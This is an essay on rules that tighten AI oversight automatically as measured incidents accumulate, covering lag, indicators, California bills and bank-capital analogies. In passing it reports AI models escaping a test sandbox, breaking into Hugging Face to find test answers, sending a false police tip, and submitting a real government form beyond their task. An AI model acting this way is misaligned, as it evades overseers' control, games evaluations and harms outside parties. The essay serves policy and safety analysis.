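# Rules That Tighten AI Oversight Automatically as Measured Harms Accumulate, and the Problem of Lag

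## What an automatic tightening rule is and what has been proposed for AI

An automatic tightening rule makes legal requirements stricter when a measured quantity crosses a stated level. Lawmakers or regulators choose the quantity, the level and the stricter requirements when they write the rule, so the tightening needs no new vote. For example, some cities restrict car traffic to reduce smog when monitoring stations record pollution above a fixed level. Central banks, financial supervisors and environmental agencies use similar rules.

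For AI, such a rule would tie the strictness of oversight to evidence of how much harm AI systems do or how capable they have become. Oversight here means the duties governments place on companies that build and run these systems, such as testing before release, outside audits, security measures and limits on where a system may operate. These duties would stay light while measured harm was low and become stricter as harm accumulated.

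Automatic tightening rules lag behind the harm they respond to. After harm occurs, someone has to notice it, report it and add it to a count, the count has to rise far enough to trigger new requirements, and companies have to put those requirements into practice. A delay of some months matters little when harm grows slowly. But the use and abilities of AI systems grow quickly, so by the time the requirements take effect, the level of harm may already be much higher than the level they were designed for.

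### The parts of a rule

A complete rule has five parts, and a proposal that leaves one of them open has left a decision for somebody to make later.

The *indicator* is the quantity that officials measure. It can be a count of incidents (events in which an AI system caused a kind of harm the rule defines), a count of near misses (events that could have caused such harm but did not), or a model's score on a test of some dangerous ability. The *averaging window* is the period over which officials average the indicator. Monthly counts of rare events vary widely by chance, and averaging keeps one unlucky month from changing the requirements for a whole industry. The *threshold* is the level the average must reach to trigger the *response*, the set of new requirements. The *loosening rule* is the condition under which requirements relax again, and without one they can only get tighter.

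The running example is an invented regulator that oversees AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as writing and running code. The regulator counts the serious incidents that agents cause, currently 4 a month. Requirements tighten automatically when the average reaches 10 a month. An incident takes 1 month to come to light, and its report takes another month, on average, to reach the official count. Once the threshold is reached, companies need 3 months to apply the new requirements, which might include an independent safety test before any new agent goes on sale.

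The regulator averages the last *w* monthly counts, where *w* is the length of the window in months, and tightens requirements if the average is 10 or more. Suppose the window is three months and the latest counts are 7, 10 and 13. The average is 10, so requirements tighten, but the monthly count has already reached 13. A one-month window would have tightened requirements a month earlier, when the count first reached 10. However, it would also tighten them after a single unusually high count of 10, even if the underlying rate had not changed.

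The *total lag* is the time between the indicator's true value crossing the threshold and stricter requirements taking effect. In the example, discovery, reporting and application take five months in total, not counting any delay from averaging.

### Proposals for AI

In May 2024, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), by 25 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The paper proposes "policies that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", so that governments would be ready for sudden breakthroughs without first having to agree on when they would come. Strict requirements would take effect if progress was rapid and relax if it was slower.

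This proposal uses capability as its indicator. The paper lists abilities that testers should look for in an AI system: copying itself without human help, persuading people on a large scale, breaking into computer systems, developing weapons, and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. It also lists measures that governments should be prepared to take against exceptionally capable systems, including licensing their development, restricting their autonomy in key social roles, and halting their deployment. The paper does not match abilities to measures or specify which scores on which tests would count as milestones.

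The loosening rule can be read in two ways. AI systems seldom lose an ability they have gained, so a requirement attached to a milestone would never lapse just because progress slowed. Either the requirements depend on the speed of progress rather than the level reached, or "relax" means that the stricter tiers never begin. Under the first reading, a pause in progress could free companies from safeguards on models that are still in use.

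Bengio and colleagues also want mandatory incident reporting to keep governments informed, but they attach no automatic consequence to the number of reports. This fits their view that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too early, and that society should prepare for the largest risks well before they materialize. On that view, a count of past harms is a poor trigger for the worst cases. They acknowledge that capability tests have a weakness too. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because the same model may do better in a slightly different setting or after further training. They conclude that decisions based on such tests need large safety margins.

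*Adaptive AI Laws*, an essay by Penn State law professor Martin Skladany, proposes a broader scheme in which legislatures pass laws now that change by themselves as AI develops. It describes several devices for doing this. A trigger puts a requirement into effect at a fixed point. A sliding scale adjusts a requirement by degrees, for example by raising taxes on the wealthy as income inequality rises. A decision tree sets out different laws for different futures. If AI puts people out of work, one branch provides supplemental unemployment benefits or a universal wage. If AI creates jobs, another improves sick leave and reduces corporate subsidies.

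The invented regulator in the running example uses a trigger, so nothing changes until the average reaches 10, when all the tightening happens at once. A sliding scale might instead add a little more mandatory testing for each incident above 4.

Skladany applies these devices to two sorts of indicator. For the power of AI models, Skladany favours triggers and sliding scales. A law could ban developers from training models on material about human behavioural weaknesses once the models pass some benchmark, or extend the ban to more weaknesses as the models improve. For the effects of AI on society, Skladany favours decision trees, such as one that restricts children's access to AI if the technology turns out to harm their education. Of the published proposals, this second group is the closest to a rule that tightens as measured harm accumulates. The education rule is modelled on the case of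 social media, which Skladany chose for another purpose but which also shows the problem of lag. The effects of social media on the young were uncertain when it first appeared, and a wave of research is only now documenting them. A law passed at the start, with educational harm as its trigger, would have restricted nothing until that research came in.

The essay does not say how to measure educational harm, over what period to measure it, or how much harm should trigger a response. The timing of the response depends on these choices, though the essay is a short argument for a way of writing law and does not offer a draft statute.

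Companies have gone furthest with *if-then commitments*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it a year later in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. A developer, or a regulator on its behalf, commits that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay deployment or even development until certain protections are in place. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. In his worked example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and it must store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them.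 A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

Ideally, experimenters would test whether a model had reached the tripwire by giving reasonably talented people without expertise the model, some money and basic equipment, asking them to build the weapon, and comparing them with a group that had everything except the model. Nobody can run that experiment, since it would mean making the weapon, so testers use easier substitutes, such as written questions on biology and chemistry. A model that does poorly on these is unlikely to be able to help build the weapon, but a good score doesn't show that it can. Karnofsky therefore suggests making the protections compulsory when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof that a model has crossed it. This buffer sets the threshold below the level that worries people.

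OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks along these lines by 2024, and sixteen companies had announced that they would produce similar ones. The three early frameworks differed in how automatic they were. OpenAI graded its models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk and allowed deployment only if a model scored "medium" or lower once protections were in place. Anthropic defined safety levels loosely modelled on those of biological laboratories, each with stricter security than the last. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework defined critical capability levels but let the company decide case by case which protections each level called for, so it had an indicator and a threshold but no fixed response.

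Skladany welcomes these commitments but finds them insufficient because they do not bind every developer, carry no penalties, and leave private firms to judge what is safe enough. All three companies have since revised their frameworks on their own authority, which supports at least the last of these objections.

If-then commitments also don't use an averaging window. They don't need one, because each new model gets its own tests and one result can be enough to trigger a commitment. A count of incidents, by contrast, combines many events at many companies and means little until enough of them have been reported. Companies' experience with capability tests therefore helps only partly with a rule that depends on accumulated harm.

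### Why commit in advance

All these authors want the response settled before the facts are in. They share a political reason, which is that people who expect dangerous AI next year can agree to the same conditional rule as people who never expect it. Karnofsky explains that the first group expects the rule to bring real protections soon, while the second expects it to require little more than some testing. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about their milestones. Skladany adds that politicians would no longer have to guess which path AI will take, and that drafting the branches of such a law would push them to think seriously about futures they now prefer not to think about yet.

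People who disagree about forecasts can most easily agree on a trigger when the harm has not yet begun. Someone who believes that no model will ever help a novice build a weapon expects to give up nothing by agreeing to strict rules that apply only if one does. But if 4 incidents are already recorded each month and the threshold is 10, both sides can estimate roughly when the rule will take effect, and their disagreement about forecasts becomes a disagreement about whether the threshold should be 8 or 20. A rule based on incidents may still be worth having, but it will be harder to agree on than the literature on capability triggers suggests.

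Another reason is that companies could read in the statute how their duties would change, which Skladany expects would give AI developers a more stable legal environment. Karnofsky describes how a company that expects its models to reach a tripwire in a certain number of years can work backwards and staff its security teams in time, and Anthropic reported having to "greatly ramp up hiring" in several teams for this purpose. The benefit is smaller when the trigger is a count of incidents, because a company can forecast the abilities of its own next model fairly well but not its competitors' accidents, which may also push the total over the threshold. Skladany's essay also defends adaptive laws as flexible because legislators could always amend them, which weakens the case that they provide stability. A schedule that legislators may rewrite next year still helps companies plan, but less than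 a fixed one would.

The reason most relevant to lag is that the response does not have to wait for a new law. Skladany observes that problems become harder to stop once they gather pace, because they affect more people, grow more entangled and take more resources to fix. If a legislature starts work only once harm is obvious, the time it needs adds to every other delay. California's experience in 2026 illustrates how long this can take.

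### What governments have done by December 2026

No AI law in force in December 2026 appears to raise its requirements automatically when the number of incidents reaches a set level. The European Union's AI Act has a different kind of automatic trigger, based on the computing used to train a single model. Once a general-purpose model's training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, regulators presume that the model carries systemic risk, and its developer has additional duties. Accumulated harm does not affect this calculation.

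California's main law on advanced AI is Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state passed in 2025 and which took effect in 2026. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the way California carries out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes the law's contents as baseline requirements for safe and secure AI. Developers of the most powerful models must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within fixed deadlines. These incident reports are the beginnings of an indicator, but the law sets no threshold to go with it, so developers owe the same duties however many reports the state receives.

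Incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 strained this arrangement. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued the company for failing to secure and monitor the testing of its models. According to Focal News's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Bonta said that experimental versions had escaped OpenAI's control and broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI afterwards acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it had lost control of models or models had gained access to outside networks. No provision of SB 53 tightened any requirement in response to that number.

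The state responded through ordinary executive and legislative action. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the executive order, which cited AI agents defeating companies' security protocols and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. The recommendations it called for came out on November 18. Legislators introduced bills on December 7 and will begin debating them in earnest in January 2027. The most ambitious bill's first limits would take effect on April 1, 2027. Even if that bill passes on schedule, the first binding limit will come at least seven months after the end of that summer, and the bill could still change or fail.

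The November recommendations would give the state considerable new power. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), sets out baseline standards written by the state, independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and wider incident reporting. Officials could order a system to be shut down immediately in an emergency. They could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Johnson (2026) reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

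None of this is automatic, because someone in the state government has to judge that an emergency exists or that self-improvement has become dangerous enough to cap. The Governor's office justified the recommendations by pointing to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments. The accumulation of incidents led to demands for tighter rules, but no one had said beforehand how many incidents would trigger a response or what the response would be.

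California's Senate Bill 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is closer to an automatic rule than any other current proposal, so it shows well what such a rule would add. The fullest analysis is *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. The bill caps the percentage of computing power that a developer may devote to research and development on frontier AI, the most advanced models. It also imposes a waiting period after the last change to a new model's weights, during which the developer may train the model further, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety work, but may not use it to automate frontier AI research.

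The limits would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past twelve months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. A company that meets both conditions would be covered automatically, but officials would decide how strict the limits are. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB*, an analysis that endorses the bill, "The government decides where those limits move over time." The bill does not yet state the percentage or the length of the wait, and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both every quarter, as Focal News reported. From July 2027, the same office could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of computing power for safety.

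SB 27 would need very little change to become an automatic tightening rule. It would already have developers publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and their use of computing power, and it includes two adjustable limits and a schedule for adjusting them. It lacks a sentence linking the reports to the limits, such as one that lowers the cap by five percentage points whenever average monthly incidents over the past half-year exceed a given number. Without that link, news that arrives at a random point in the quarter waits six weeks on average for the next review, and officials then still have to decide what to do. This arrangement leaves them free to respond to events that a formula would not cover, but it also makes the result depend heavily on who holds the office. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it poorly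 or too aggressively, but does so now because the situation has become urgent.

Some of the bill's supporters think even this timetable is too slow. Lifland and colleagues' median forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher all fall in 2027, the earliest in May, one month after the first limits would begin. They also point out that independent verification of the monthly reports would not become compulsory until October 2028. For the first eighteen months, the officials adjusting the limits would rely on figures that no outsider had to check. A formula would depend on the same unchecked figures and would apply any wrong ones automatically.

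A second bill, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53 by placing evaluators inside the companies and making enforcement firmer. White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Congress seems unable to compromise on AI safety and that state legislatures are stepping in. The most developed public plans for tightening AI oversight as conditions worsen are therefore state plans, and they leave the tightening to officials' judgment.

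### The delays in order

An automatic rule shortens only one of the delays between harm and response. In the order in which they occur, they are:

1. Discovery is the time until someone notices that an AI system has caused harm, which is 1 month in the running example.
2. Reporting is the time from an incident's discovery to its arrival in the official count, another month on average.
3. Averaging adds delay because the average of a rising count still includes the lower months from the start of the window.
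4. Decision is the time between the average reaching the threshold and the order to tighten, which an automatic rule cuts to the wait for the next scheduled calculation and a legislature can stretch to most of a year.
5. Application is the time that companies need to put the new requirements into practice, 3 months in the example.

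## Choosing what to measure

The length of the first delay, discovery, depends on what the regulator measures. Officials could track the harm people suffer, the incidents that cause it, near misses, or scores on capability tests. Earlier indicators give them more time to respond but predict less reliably how much harm will follow.

| Indicator | When it moves | Noise | Who holds the data | Link to the harm that matters |
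|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm suffered (deaths, injuries, money lost) | Last | High, because a few large losses dominate | Hospitals, insurers, courts, police | Closest, if someone can show that AI was the cause |
| Incidents | Once someone notices the harm | High while counts are small | Developers, deployers, journalists | Close, but depends on the definition |
| Near misses | Before harm | Lower, but rises and falls with how hard people look | Mostly developers and deployers | Uncertain |
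| Capability tests | Often before release | Low | Developers and outside testers | Weakest |

The public wants less harm, but harm takes the longest to measure. If an AI agent leaks a hospital's records, the regulator may know about the leak within weeks, but courts and insurers can need years to work out the cost, and someone has to show that the agent was at fault. Counting incidents avoids the wait for the final cost, but the count includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported.

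Most public counts are based on news reports. The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points out that such databases favour highly visible events, so a rise in press interest in AI can look like a rise in harm. The model in the public health paper therefore uses Google search trends to separate changes in risk from changes in attention. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems, which the public databases cannot. A regulator that wants a trustworthy count has to make companies hand over those data.

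Near misses come earlier than harms and are usually more common, which makes the count steadier. Chance variation in a monthly count of independent events is roughly the square root of its average. A count that averages 4 therefore typically varies by 2, or half its average, while one that averages 100 varies by 10, or a tenth. But a company that installs better monitoring will record more near misses the next month, even if its agents behave as before. Aviation has a mature system for reporting near misses confidentially. *Quantifying Automation Risk* describes the equivalents in healthcare AI and content moderation as less standardised.

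Capability tests can give the earliest warning, since developers can run them before release. But they measure what a model could do, and the harm also depends on who uses the model, for what purpose, and with what safeguards.

Regulators have to decide for themselves what separates an incident from a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "incident" for both, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. If the regulator in the running example also counted near misses as incidents, its count would rise above 4 a month without any change in the agents.

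### Totals and rates

Suppose that next year agents cause 8 serious incidents a month, up from 4, while the number of tasks people give them rises from 1 million to 3 million a month. The rate would fall from 4 to about 2.7 incidents per million tasks, so each task would be about a third less risky, even though total harm would double.

The running example's threshold is 10 serious incidents a month in total, so the rule is now closer to tightening oversight. A rule with a threshold of 10 per million tasks would be further from doing so. If both trends continued for two more years, agents would cause 32 serious incidents a month but only 1.2 per million tasks, and the rule based on the rate would still not have tightened oversight.

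A count of harms cannot show whether a system has become safer unless it is compared with the amount of use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about self-driving cars, because a company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to record crashes. But people harmed by AI agents gain nothing from the number of tasks that went well, so a rule meant to limit accumulated harm should follow the total. The objection is that a safe and popular technology will eventually cross any fixed count simply by spreading. One answer is to tighten requirements when the total reaches a set level, and to use the rate of harm per use to help choose how to tighten them. Agents need better testing if the rate is rising, but limits on where they may operate would help more if only use is rising.

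The choice between measuring total harms and measuring harms relative to use already matters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI use with an index of incidents and finds that use is rising substantially faster, a result that held up under extensive checks. On those figures, a rule based on the rate of incidents relative to use would not tighten. But the incident index is weak, as the paper acknowledges, because it mixes actual harms, misuse that companies blocked, and lawsuits over alleged harms.

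Denominators can also be poor. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses the autonomous miles recorded by California's motor vehicle department, which is close to ideal. For deepfakes, it estimates the number of tools in use from the stars that people give software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which is only an indirect measure of how many fake videos are made. For AI agents, the regulator might use tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. But if new agents used ten times as many tokens for the same task, the rate of harm per token would fall by 90% without anyone being safer. Completed tasks or hours of operation would be better, although companies hold those figures too.

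### Severity weights and rare catastrophes

A plain count treats an agent that deletes a company's files and an agent that shuts down a hospital as equal. Severity weights correct this. The regulator sorts incidents into classes, multiplies the number in each class by a weight, and adds up the results:

weighted count = (weight 1 × number in class 1) + (weight 2 × number in class 2) + …

Suppose an ordinary serious incident has a weight of 1 and a grave one a weight of 10. A month with 4 ordinary incidents scores 4. A month with 3 ordinary incidents and 1 grave one scores 13, which is over the threshold.

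Weighting incidents by severity brings the indicator closer to the harm that matters but makes it noisier. If agents cause 4 ordinary incidents a month, each with a weight of 1, and one grave incident every ten months, with a weight of 10, the grave incidents add only 1 to an average monthly score of 5. If incidents occur independently, each class adds its weight squared times its average monthly number to the variance, a standard measure of how much the score varies. The ordinary incidents add 4 and the grave ones 10, so the grave incidents account for about 70% of the variance. A regulator that gives grave incidents much more weight than ordinary ones will need a longer averaging window or a higher threshold.

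No weight helps with catastrophes that have not happened yet, because any weight times zero is zero. Suppose that new models raise the frequency of some catastrophe from once in twenty years to once in two. The chance of getting through the next year without one is still about 61%, so officials would probably see no change in the count over that year despite a tenfold rise in risk. Even for severe car crashes, a much less extreme case, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* estimates that demonstrating a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The first catastrophe counted would also be the event the rule was supposed to prevent. The rule therefore has to respond to near misses and capability tests, however loosely they track the final harm.

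### The Hugging Face breach

A near miss, or even a real break-in, can trigger tighter rules only if the definition of measured harm includes it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials among other methods, to look for the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

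Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI disclosed five days later that its own models were responsible. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reported that SB 53 also did not cover further incidents of unauthorised access by models from Anthropic and Meta.

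The reason is the definition of a reportable incident, which New York and Illinois share. Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, and only if the incident demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". KQED said the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less sure, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill and apparently never planned for an attack on a real company. They think the requirement about catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet.

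They also object that a report is supposed to start an investigation, but a company often cannot tell whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, so a definition that leaves out the year's best-known case defeats part of the law's purpose. Legislators made the definition narrow partly on purpose. San Francisco Public Press reported that, before the law passed, they limited a duty to report hacking to cases where physical harm occurred. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

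That defence is reasonable for a law that only collects reports, but the same definition would keep an automatic tightening rule from working. If the regulator in the running example had used it, agents could have broken into ten companies in a month while the official count stayed at zero.

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, responded in September 2026 with a brief by Zaheed Kara, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The first two of its seven recommendations would change what regulators count. Mandatory reporting would include near misses, and it would cover models during training, evaluation and internal use as well as after release. Two more would improve the evidence through more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to whoever runs it and rules on which data developers must keep. Kara also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses,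 and trials of "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage companies to report early and candidly. The last recommendation would require developers to plan how to fix failures, and have someone check that they do and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Europe's rules fall short on some of these points too. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the breach, but the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation.

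Near misses should be counted separately if a tightening rule depends on the reports. If they outnumbered serious incidents by three to one, adding them to the running example's total would raise it from 4 to 16, and requirements would tighten because the definition had changed. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law can ask for reports on many kinds of event when the reports are easy to file, and keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. A regulator could likewise collect reports widely and let only some categories count towards tightening.

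*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) stresses that collecting information on incidents does not in itself reduce risk. A tightening rule would at least require somebody to act on the total measured harm.

### A test on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for gaps like the one in SB 53 systematically. They drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, borrowing from existing AI law and from the rules of fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. An assessor applies the criteria in order:

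1. Discard the event if AI did not help cause it.
2. Discard it if existing law puts it out of scope, as with some military uses.
3. Escalate immediately, without waiting for harm, if a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone stole model weights, or if the developer lost control.
4. Group the event with earlier ones that share its root cause, and judge them together.
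5. Identify the type of harm and grade its severity on a five-level scale.
6. Check whether containing it requires several countries to cooperate.
7. Check whether permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. Issue an alert for a near miss that reveals a weakness elsewhere.

The third criterion follows the World Health Organization's rule that a single case of smallpox requires notification. A threshold of one suits events that are too dangerous to let accumulate.

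The team worked through ten documented incidents, considering what evidence officials would have had at different times. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. Five incidents ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in no action. Sudden, severe events in which AI played a clear role were mostly easy to assess. One of these, a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, went straight to escalation.

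Harm that builds up from many small events was much harder to classify. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, and the whole pattern 4 or 5. Their fourth criterion covers this harm by grouping the images. SB 53, however, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. EU rules already require financial companies to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

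The severity scale failed in another way, because it offers no way to add scores across categories of harm. The deepfake case and a case of psychological harm from chatbots each scored 3 in several categories but did not reach 4 in any. Yet the paper reports that both cases passed the severity test, which requires at least a 4, once the assessors had grouped the events. The escalation therefore seems to have depended more on the assessors' judgement than on the scale, and an automatic rule has no assessor to make that adjustment. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that severity levels contain value judgements, and that scales favour harms that are easy to quantify, such as deaths and property damage.

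Thresholds in current law are also a problem. The EU's AI Act counts certain breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents, but developers have no measurable test for one. SB 53 has measurable thresholds, but they are very high, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both thresholds. The European financial rules use more moderate figures, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

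Even with a good definition, what gets counted depends on who can see the event. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. Gomez and Machado add in a companion essay, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, that some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems and were detected only by intelligence agencies and journalists. A count built from company reports would miss such events even if the companies were honest.

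For some harms, counting events makes no sense. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This harm has no start or end date, so a trigger based on whether it exists would always be on, and a trigger based on single events would never go off. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring it as banks monitor fraud, where some loss is normal and managers step in when losses exceed a set tolerance. Governments and companies would first agree on categories of harm, since OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure overlapping but different things. Developers would then measure continuously rather than publish occasional studies. Finally, regulators would set the tolerance and respond when harm spikes above the baseline, keeps rising, or crosses a fixed level.

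The fixed level is essential because a rule that responds only to unusual change treats today's harm as acceptable. If the baseline is updated regularly, slow growth may never look unusual. The number of people at risk can also grow while prevalence stays the same. If ChatGPT's users doubled and the share at risk stayed at 0.07%, another 500,000 people would be at risk. Gomez and colleagues add that reliable baselines need far more data than anyone outside the companies now has, and that without common rules each developer will in effect set its own.

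Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often such criteria fail, and the people who designed the framework also judged the results. The study is better evidence that particular gaps exist than that these eight criteria would close them.

### Bank capital

US banking has used an automatic rule with a late indicator for more than thirty years. Congress created the rule, called prompt corrective action, in 1991, after critics blamed regulators for acting too slowly in the savings and loan crisis. The indicator is a bank's capital, roughly its assets minus its debts, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. A bank can count as well capitalised if its total capital is at least 10% of its risk-adjusted assets. Below 8% it is undercapitalised and must submit a plan to restore its capital. Below 6% it is significantly undercapitalised and faces harsher measures. If its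 tangible equity, a stricter definition of capital, falls to 2% of total assets, regulators must generally close it within 90 days.

The 2008 financial crisis was the rule's first serious test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the results in *Bank Regulation* (2011). From January 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into the undercapitalised categories. Of these, 270 failed, all at a loss to the deposit insurance fund, and only 30 were open and clearly out of trouble at the end. Another 25 banks failed without ever triggering the rule. The median loss to the fund was 27.7% of assets at banks that had gone through prompt corrective action and 29.1% at those that had not. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the rule appeared to have reduced losses by one to three percentage points, too little to distinguish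 from chance. In all, more than 300 failures from 2007 onwards cost the fund an estimated total of about $60 billion.

Capital falls late because borrowers stop paying and earnings drop before the bank records the losses that reduce its capital. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters. Forty percent of the 270 were already in one of the two worst categories when the rule first applied to them, and so had skipped the stage meant for early repair.

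Supervisors often had earlier information. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a watch list, typically for 631 days before they failed. But being on the list did not require anyone to act. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, about 28% faced no other enforcement action until their last 90 days. The indicator that did require regulators to act came late.

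The regulators told GAO that Congress had not designed the rule for so steep a decline. They also said it had made closures more orderly and encouraged banks to hold more capital than the minimum. The benefit of that extra capital would not show up in GAO's comparison of losses, which includes only banks that failed, so the rule may have done more good than the comparison suggests. The losses are still a poor result for a rule whose main purpose was to prevent them.

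GAO tested other indicators and found several that gave one to two years' warning. The strongest was the share of loans on which borrowers had fallen behind. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%. The same size of increase in the concentration of lending in a few sectors raised the chance to 3.7%. Low earnings and a shortage of assets that the bank could sell quickly were also warning signs. A model combining such measures estimated that, in early 2008, the average failure risk was about 20% for banks that later failed without triggering the rule and 3% for healthy banks. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, a measure of risk within the capital categories, and higher capital thresholds.

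Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 without its capital ratio falling much. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) puts the parent company's main capital ratio at 12% at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of similar size. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Accounting rules let banks leave such losses out of their capital if they intend to hold the bonds to maturity. More than 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), they asked for about $42 billion in one day, almost a quarter of all deposits. The bank closed the next day. The cost to the insurance fund was first estimated at $20 billion and later at $16.1 billion.

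The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* shows that an internal report in June 2022 listed the bank's parent among those with the largest unrealised bond losses relative to capital. Supervisors had raised concerns about its access to cash as early as 2018. They began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. A low count of serious AI incidents could similarly reassure officials while escapes from test environments became more common.

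In 2024 GAO asked Congress to consider compulsory triggers based on measures other than capital, and in February 2026 it reported that Congress had not acted. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which runs the insurance fund, saw benefits in such triggers but warned that the measures relevant to past crises might not be relevant to the next. This is a bigger concern for AI, because new models can cause kinds of harm that no earlier model could. A regulator can reduce the risk of tracking the wrong measure by using several indicators. The regulator in the running example could tighten requirements after 10 serious incidents or 40 near misses in a month, whichever came first, though adding a second trigger would also cause more false alarms.

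## Correcting the count for late and missing reports

Whatever a regulator counts, the official figure for the latest month will usually be too low. Some of that month's incidents are still unnoticed. Companies know about others but have not yet reported them, and some will never be reported. Better monitoring detects incidents sooner, and a statistical correction can allow for late reports. Neither helps much with incidents that no one ever reports, which a regulator can estimate only with evidence from outside the reporting system.

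### How late reports arrive

Discovering an incident can take much longer than reporting it. During testing in July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected the tip about two months later, in late September, and that the police heard about it in early October.

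In another case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It did this once in May and 19 times in August (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Anthropic told the department on October 8, about five months after the first submission. The department had processed none of the applications.

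If a regulator treated each application as an incident and dated it by when its report arrived, October would show 20 incidents that all happened earlier. Dating them by when they happened would add 1 to May and 19 to August. That is more accurate, but old figures would keep changing.
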